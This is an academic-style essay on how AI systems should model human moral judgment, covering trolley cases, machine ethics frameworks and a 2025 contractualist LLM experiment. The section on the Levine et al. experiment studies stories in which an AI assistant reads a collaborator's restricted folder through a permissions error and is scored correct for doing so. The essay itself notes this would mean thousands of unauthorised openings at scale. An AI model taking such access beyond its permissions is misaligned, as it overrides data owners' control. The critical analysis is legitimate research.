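A developer who can adjust how sensitive a model is to context has to decide how sensitive it should be. That decision depends partly on which of the three hypotheses about lay judgment is true, because they imply different designs. It is also partly a moral decision, because people who switch frameworks from one problem to the next may be wrong to do so.

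### Designing for each hypothesis

Suppose a hospital trains a system on ordinary people's judgments about which patient should get a canceled appointment. The slot is free in every training case, so giving it to the patient who will benefit most breaks no duty. The hospital then uses the system to decide whether to take an appointment it has promised to Ann and give it to Ben, who needs it more. The change would do 3 points of good, but breaking the promise has a seriousness of 5. If people subtract the seriousness of the breach from the good done, they will rate the change at −2 and reject it. The system's training cases included no broken promises, so it rates the change at 3 and gives Ann's appointment to Ben.

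Nobody changed framework in this example, so designers should look for gaps in the training data before they blame a failure on switching. The hospital can close this gap by adding cases with promised appointments until the system weighs promises as heavily as people do. Suppose the hospital then uses the improved system to decide whether to tell a patient's sister about an inherited disease that the patient wants to keep secret. Telling her would do 4 points of good but break a duty of confidence rated 2 for seriousness, so the system gives the disclosure a score of 2 and approves it.

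If the framework depends on the scenario, most people might give duty three times as much weight when the problem concerns secrets. They would then rate telling the sister at 4 − 6 = −2, and the system would be wrong about nearly everyone. Training it on more judgments about appointments wouldn't help. The system would have to detect that the problem is of a new type, then use weights learned from that type or leave the decision to a person.

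If the framework depends on the person, the weight of 1 that the system learned could be an average across people who disagree. Perhaps 80% of people give duty a weight of 0.5 and 20% give it a weight of 3, whatever the problem. The average weight learned from appointments would then also apply to secrets, but the hospital would still have to decide how to combine people's views. In Ann's case, the 80% would rate the change at 0.5 and narrowly accept it, while the 20% would rate it at −12. Ann would lose her appointment under a majority vote, but she would keep it if the hospital averaged the ratings, because the average is −2. A developer who trains the system on majority labels has chosen the vote, perhaps without noticing.

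If person and problem interact, the hospital needs both each person's weights for each type of problem and a way to combine them, because someone who is strict about promises may be relaxed about secrets. If 20 judgments are enough to learn one person's weights for one type, five types will take 100.

A system that serves one person could follow that person's values, but its decisions may affect others. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that personal AI systems be "reasonably steerable", meaning that an assistant would follow its user's values unless that would seriously harm other people or stop their assistants from achieving their goals.

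### Features that shouldn't matter

Even perfect knowledge of how people judge wouldn't show how a machine should judge. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, appeal to the "is-ought gap", the principle that no moral conclusion follows from premises without moral content. Someone could add the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are, but would then have to defend it against cases like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from people on Twitter and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks.

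The footbridge case is a good test of which human reactions a machine should copy. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues compared four versions of it to separate the effects of standing near the victim, touching him, and moving him with one's own muscles, which they call "personal force". According to Greene (2016), personal force and the use of the victim as a means strongly influence people's disapproval when both are present.

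Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that findings like these matter for ethics. One of his examples is juries in death penalty cases. If research shows that race affects their decisions, and it ought not to, some of those decisions are bad. By the same reasoning, if personal force affects people's verdicts about the footbridge and ought not to, some of those verdicts are bad.

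The people whose judgments the machine would copy tend to agree with this argument's moral premise. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), direct physical force affects people's intuitions, but people tend to regard it as morally irrelevant. A designer who wants to match lay morality therefore has to choose between people's verdicts about the case and their view that physical force is irrelevant.

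Copying the verdicts could be especially harmful in a machine. Software can open a valve or reroute a train, but it rarely pushes anyone, so a system that had learned the human aversion to personal force would seldom apply it. It would judge most of the harms it could cause by the more lenient standard people apply to pulling the switch.

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the philosopher Peter Singer attributes the aversion to evolution. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved an immediate emotional response to such violence. Diverting a train has been possible for only a century or two, so it doesn't provoke the same response. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, and concludes that looking for a principle to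 justify the different verdicts is pointless.

Singer relied partly on Greene's early response times, which he called preliminary. McGuire and colleagues later traced the pattern in those times to a few scenarios. Dale and Gawronski report in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists reject Greene's dual-process theory on empirical grounds. But the argument modeled on the juries depends only on the finding that personal force affects people's verdicts and the premise that it shouldn't, so it can be made without that theory.

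Greene's broader argument does need the theory. In a talk published by Edge, he compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient, and a manual mode, which is slower but can handle new kinds of problems. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science* (Lott, 2016) explains his argument that automatic reactions work well only where trial and error has shaped them, whether in a person's own life, in a culture or through evolution. It would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to be reliable on unfamiliar problems. Greene suspects that a problem is unfamiliar if it comes from recent cultural change, or if people disagree about it without disagreeing about the facts. He thinks automatic reactions support typical deontological judgments, so he concludes that we should rely more on consequentialist reasoning about such problems. Many decisions that people now hand to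 machines would count as unfamiliar by this test.

Lott objects that the science contributes nothing to the moral conclusion. He considers Greene's example of a couple who were separated as children, fell in love as adults and have taken precautions against having children. Even if revulsion at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, he argues, whether we should condemn the couple depends only on whether there is a good reason to. Similarly, if it is wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley, pushing him is wrong even if our horror at the push evolved for some other purpose.

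This seems right about justification, but designers still need the science to find out what a model has learned. A model fitted to people's verdicts about pushing may have learned a principle about using people or an aversion to muscular force. Only experiments that separate the two can show a designer which one to defend.

A designer who decides to ignore personal force must also decide which verdict to change, because a machine can treat the two trolley cases alike by intervening in both or in neither. Singer and Greene favor consequentialism, but they need a further argument for it, as Singer acknowledges. The principle against using people doesn't easily explain the pattern of lay verdicts either. Singer describes a version in which the switch sends the trolley around a loop, where a large stranger's body stops it. This uses the stranger as a means, yet Singer reports that most people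 think flipping the switch is right.

### Machine ethics without intuitions

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, want designers to stop using moral intuitions. They criticize a system by Michael and Susan Anderson that learns rules from ethicists' judgments about health care. Hooker and Kim argue that irrelevant cues influence intuitions, that professional ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's, and that the system can't help when ethicists disagree. They concede that the review they cite about ethicists mostly covers whether ethicists live by their beliefs. Kim and colleagues later cite more direct studies of ethicists' judgments.

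In their alternative, every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which is easy to program. An action passes the generalization test if its reasons would still apply when everyone who had them acted the same way. Stealing a watch because you want one and can get away with it fails, since if everyone did this, shops would lock up their watches and thieves could no longer get away with it. The action must also respect autonomy, which means it may not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. Among the actions that pass both tests, the machine should choose one that it can reasonably expect to do the most good.

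These tests don't mention touching or muscular force. Pushing the man off the footbridge ends all his plans, and diverting the trolley does the same to the man on the side track. If letting the five die doesn't count as interference, the machine must refuse to intervene in either case. If it does count, every option violates someone's autonomy, so the machine has no permissible option. Hooker and Kim don't analyze "interference" further. In Kim and colleagues' later version, a driver who fails to brake for a pedestrian violates the pedestrian's autonomy, so omissions can count. But a driver may be responsible for a car in a way that a bystander isn't responsible for a trolley.

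A machine that refused in both cases would contradict the 81% of people in the international survey who would divert the trolley. Hooker and Kim could accept this, because they aren't trying to match lay verdicts. But their argument against the Andersons relies on a lay verdict. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which raises its share price and benefits ten thousand people. To forbid this, a system that adds up scores would have to count the violation of her autonomy as −10,001, though −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This is a good objection to fixed scores, but it works because readers already believe the company shouldn't frame her.

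Their machine could still behave differently from one country to another while keeping the same ethical framework. Kim and colleagues give the example of a car that enters a busy road without waiting for a gap. This is dangerous where other drivers don't expect it, but can be acceptable where they do and make allowances. The machine would use a survey of drivers to learn what others expect, then apply its ethical principle to decide how to act.

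The generalization test also depends on how someone describes the reasons for an action. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late to meet his boss. Such meetings are rare, so he could probably get away with it even if every driver did the same. But if he would also use the siren when late to pick up his children, his real reason is that being on time matters, and if all drivers acted on that reason, the city would crack down. Asking what he would do in a similar case is a sensible check, but someone has to think of the right case. Researchers have the same trouble deciding what counts as one type of problem.

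### Several duties, or an agreement

The Andersons based their system on the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. None of these duties always outweighs the rest, so what someone should do depends on which duties apply and how strongly. If Ross is right, a woman who thinks mainly about results when she spends a budget, and about keeping her word when she has made a promise, is judging both cases correctly, and a machine that copied her would be copying good judgment.

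In one of the Andersons' examples, a patient refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons score each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, giving (0, 1, −2) to notifying and (0, −1, 2) to not notifying. They treat not notifying as correct, following two biomedical ethicists. From cases like this, the system learned to challenge a patient's decision only if the decision isn't fully autonomous and would either cause harm or sacrifice a large benefit. The same rule therefore has it leave a clear-headed patient alone but allows it to challenge a confused one. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying a supervisor doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't interfere with anything she plans to do.

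Ross's duties don't explain why pushing would be worse than pulling a switch. Both acts kill one person and save five, and avoiding physical contact isn't one of the duties. But Ross wrote that the "moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", and compared them to sense perceptions in science. A widespread conviction that pushing is worse would then be evidence that his list is missing a duty, perhaps a duty not to use people.

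Singer rejects the comparison with science. A scientific theory has to explain observations, and scientists can't discard them without some account of what went wrong. A moral theory is a guide to what we should do, and in his view it could contradict all our intuitions and still be better than its rivals. But Singer and a follower of Ross could agree about personal force. The follower of Ross could treat the reaction to force as an illusion, because Singer's evolutionary story is an account of what went wrong, and people's own belief that force is irrelevant is also a conviction.

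On agreement-based views, people are right to judge two types of problem differently if those affected would agree to different arrangements for each. In both the footbridge and switch cases, what the six people would agree to depends on when they negotiate. The man on the bridge and the man on the side track would each veto his own death, but people who didn't yet know where they would be standing might accept both acts. Either way, personal force makes no difference to the agreement. The six might still want a general rule against pushing people, because most pushes do only harm, but the footbridge case is unusual enough to justify an exception.

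The switch between need and taste in the division of fruit is easier to defend. Someone who equalizes the vitamin Jones and Smith get, but not their enjoyment, can say that health matters more than pleasure, and many people would agree even after learning that this difference had changed their answer. Designers could show respondents which feature changed their verdicts, ask whether it should have, and copy only the switches that people stand by. Some people will invent a justification for whatever they said first, so it would help to ask a separate group that hasn't judged the cases.

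### A proposal based on imagined agreements

Levine and colleagues' 2025 paper applies resource-rational contractualism to machines, so that an AI system would aim for what the affected people would agree to but use rules where rules are good enough. In the paper's formula, a system chooses the method m that maximizes the expected value of

(product of everyone's gains from the arrangement m recommends) − (cost of using m).

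Suppose two people are affected. Following a rule gives each of them a gain of 3 and takes 1 unit of effort, for a score of 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. Simulating a negotiation gives them gains of 3 and 4 and takes 5 units of effort, for a score of 3 × 4 − 5 = 7, so the system follows the rule.

The formula has a technical problem because its answer depends on the units. Measuring gains and costs in units half as large doubles every number without changing anything real. The rule then scores 6 × 6 − 2 = 34 and the negotiation scores 6 × 8 − 10 = 38, so the system now negotiates. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, and a designer could fix the problem by converting the product into the same units as the cost.

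To demonstrate the approach, Levine and colleagues tested four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) on 240 stories about AI assistants. In the 120 "hard" stories, breaking a rule does little harm and benefits everyone involved. For example, an assistant working on a $1 million grant proposal needs a data point from a restricted folder. The folder belongs to a collaborator, Dr. Chen, who can't be reached, but an error in its permissions lets the assistant read the file. In the "easy" stories, breaking the rule does serious harm for a small benefit. In one, Dr. Chen's folder contains confidential genetic data about patients, and the assistant wants a date for a footnote.

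The researchers gave each model four prompts. In the minimal prompt, they asked for a yes or no. In the second, they told the model to apply simple rules, and in the third, to simulate a negotiation among everyone affected. In the combined prompt, they told it to choose between these two methods, using negotiation only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. They measured effort by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, the model produced.

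| Prompt | Easy stories | Hard stories | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nearly perfect | Fairly accurate | Very low |
| Rules | Nearly perfect | Often wrong | Low |
| Negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Highest |
| Combined | Nearly perfect | Accurate | Between rules and negotiation |

The combined prompt seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. Levine and colleagues describe the experiment as an initial illustration and say future tests need a wider range of moral trade-offs.

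The main objection is that the researchers took the correct answers from the theory they were illustrating. They decided what the parties would agree to and labeled that answer correct, without asking any lay respondents. In the negotiation prompt, they also told the models to treat the negotiated result as the moral answer and to ignore prior assumptions about rights or virtue. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models could follow the method, not that it gives the right answers.

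The stories also can't show that agreement is a better goal than total welfare, because a utilitarian would break the rule in the hard stories, where the benefits far exceed the harm, and keep it in the easy ones, where the harm far exceeds the benefits. The correct answer is "yes" in every hard story and "no" in every easy one, so a model that answers "yes" whenever a story involves a large shared benefit will look like a skilled negotiator. A better test would include important cases in which the owner would refuse and trivial ones in which she would agree.

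The story about Dr. Chen also raises a problem that a human assistant wouldn't face to the same degree. The negotiation prompt tells the model to assume that its answer won't necessarily set a precedent, but the same model may make similar decisions in thousands of offices. If it opens 10,000 restricted files because it expects the owners to consent, and it is right 95% of the time, it will open 500 against the owners' wishes. Universalization, which means considering what would happen if every assistant felt free to open restricted files, might work better. The proposal includes this method, but the experiment didn't test it.

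### What people want from robots

People may also want machines to behave differently from humans. Kim and colleagues treat such expectations as facts that can affect what is right, for example by creating an implied promise about how a machine will act, but they deny that expectations alone determine what is right.

*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) describes a 2016 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which a human or a robot could divert a runaway mine train, killing one person to save four. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving the train alone than for diverting it, but they blamed a human or a human-looking robot more for diverting it. So the standard people apply to a machine may depend on what it looks like.

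Wächter and Lindner had 30 students in Germany talk with Immanuel, a humanlike robot head that an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel described dilemmas that four robot "colleagues" had faced. The students said what each robot should do, learned what it had done, and rated how much blame it deserved on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the median ratings.

| Dilemma | "Utilitarian" choice | Blame | Other choice | Blame | Students who preferred the "utilitarian" choice |
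|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old man neglects his health | Lie to motivate him | 35 | Don't lie | 10 | 16 |
| A child wants to see a forbidden movie | Allow it | 80 | Obey the parent | 0 | 2 |
| A cashier gives €10 too much change | Donate it to an orphanage | 70 | Return it | 0 | 3 |
| A runaway mine train will kill four | Divert it, killing one | 30 | Let it continue | 50 | 24 |

A robot that always made the utilitarian choice would receive 215 points of blame, compared with 60 for one that followed the deontological rules Wächter and Lindner considered most realistic. Nearly all of the difference comes from the movie and change scenarios. About 15 students rated each choice, and the differences in the lie and train scenarios could be due to chance.

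The utilitarian robot's total depends heavily on which actions the researchers count as utilitarian. They acknowledge that donating the €10 might do no more good than returning it, since the cashier has to cover the loss. A utilitarian could also obey the parent, to protect the child and keep the parent's trust. A utilitarian robot that returned the money and refused the movie would get only 65 points, about the same as the deontological robot. The students may have objected to breaking rules for small or doubtful benefits, and a careful utilitarian would also avoid doing that.

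Wächter and Lindner also considered a robot that ranks values such as conformity, tradition and benevolence, which would get between 40 and 65 points, depending on how it settled conflicts between equally ranked values. Its low score is unsurprising because they derived the ranking from the same blame ratings. But this robot obeys the parent, returns the money and diverts the train, as most of the students wanted. Since every student stated a preference in all four dilemmas, at least 19 of the 30 (24 + 28 + 27 − 60) must have wanted all three. A robot that copied the students' pattern would therefore draw little blame, whether the students were switching frameworks or were deontologists who permit diverting a train.

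The students judged only robots, so the study can't show whether they would have judged people differently. Researchers could give the same respondents the story about Dr. Chen's file twice, once with a human assistant and once with an AI system, in random order and some weeks apart. If respondents let the human open the file but not the machine, designers couldn't rely on data about how people judge one another, because even a machine that followed those judgments perfectly would do things that people accept only from humans.
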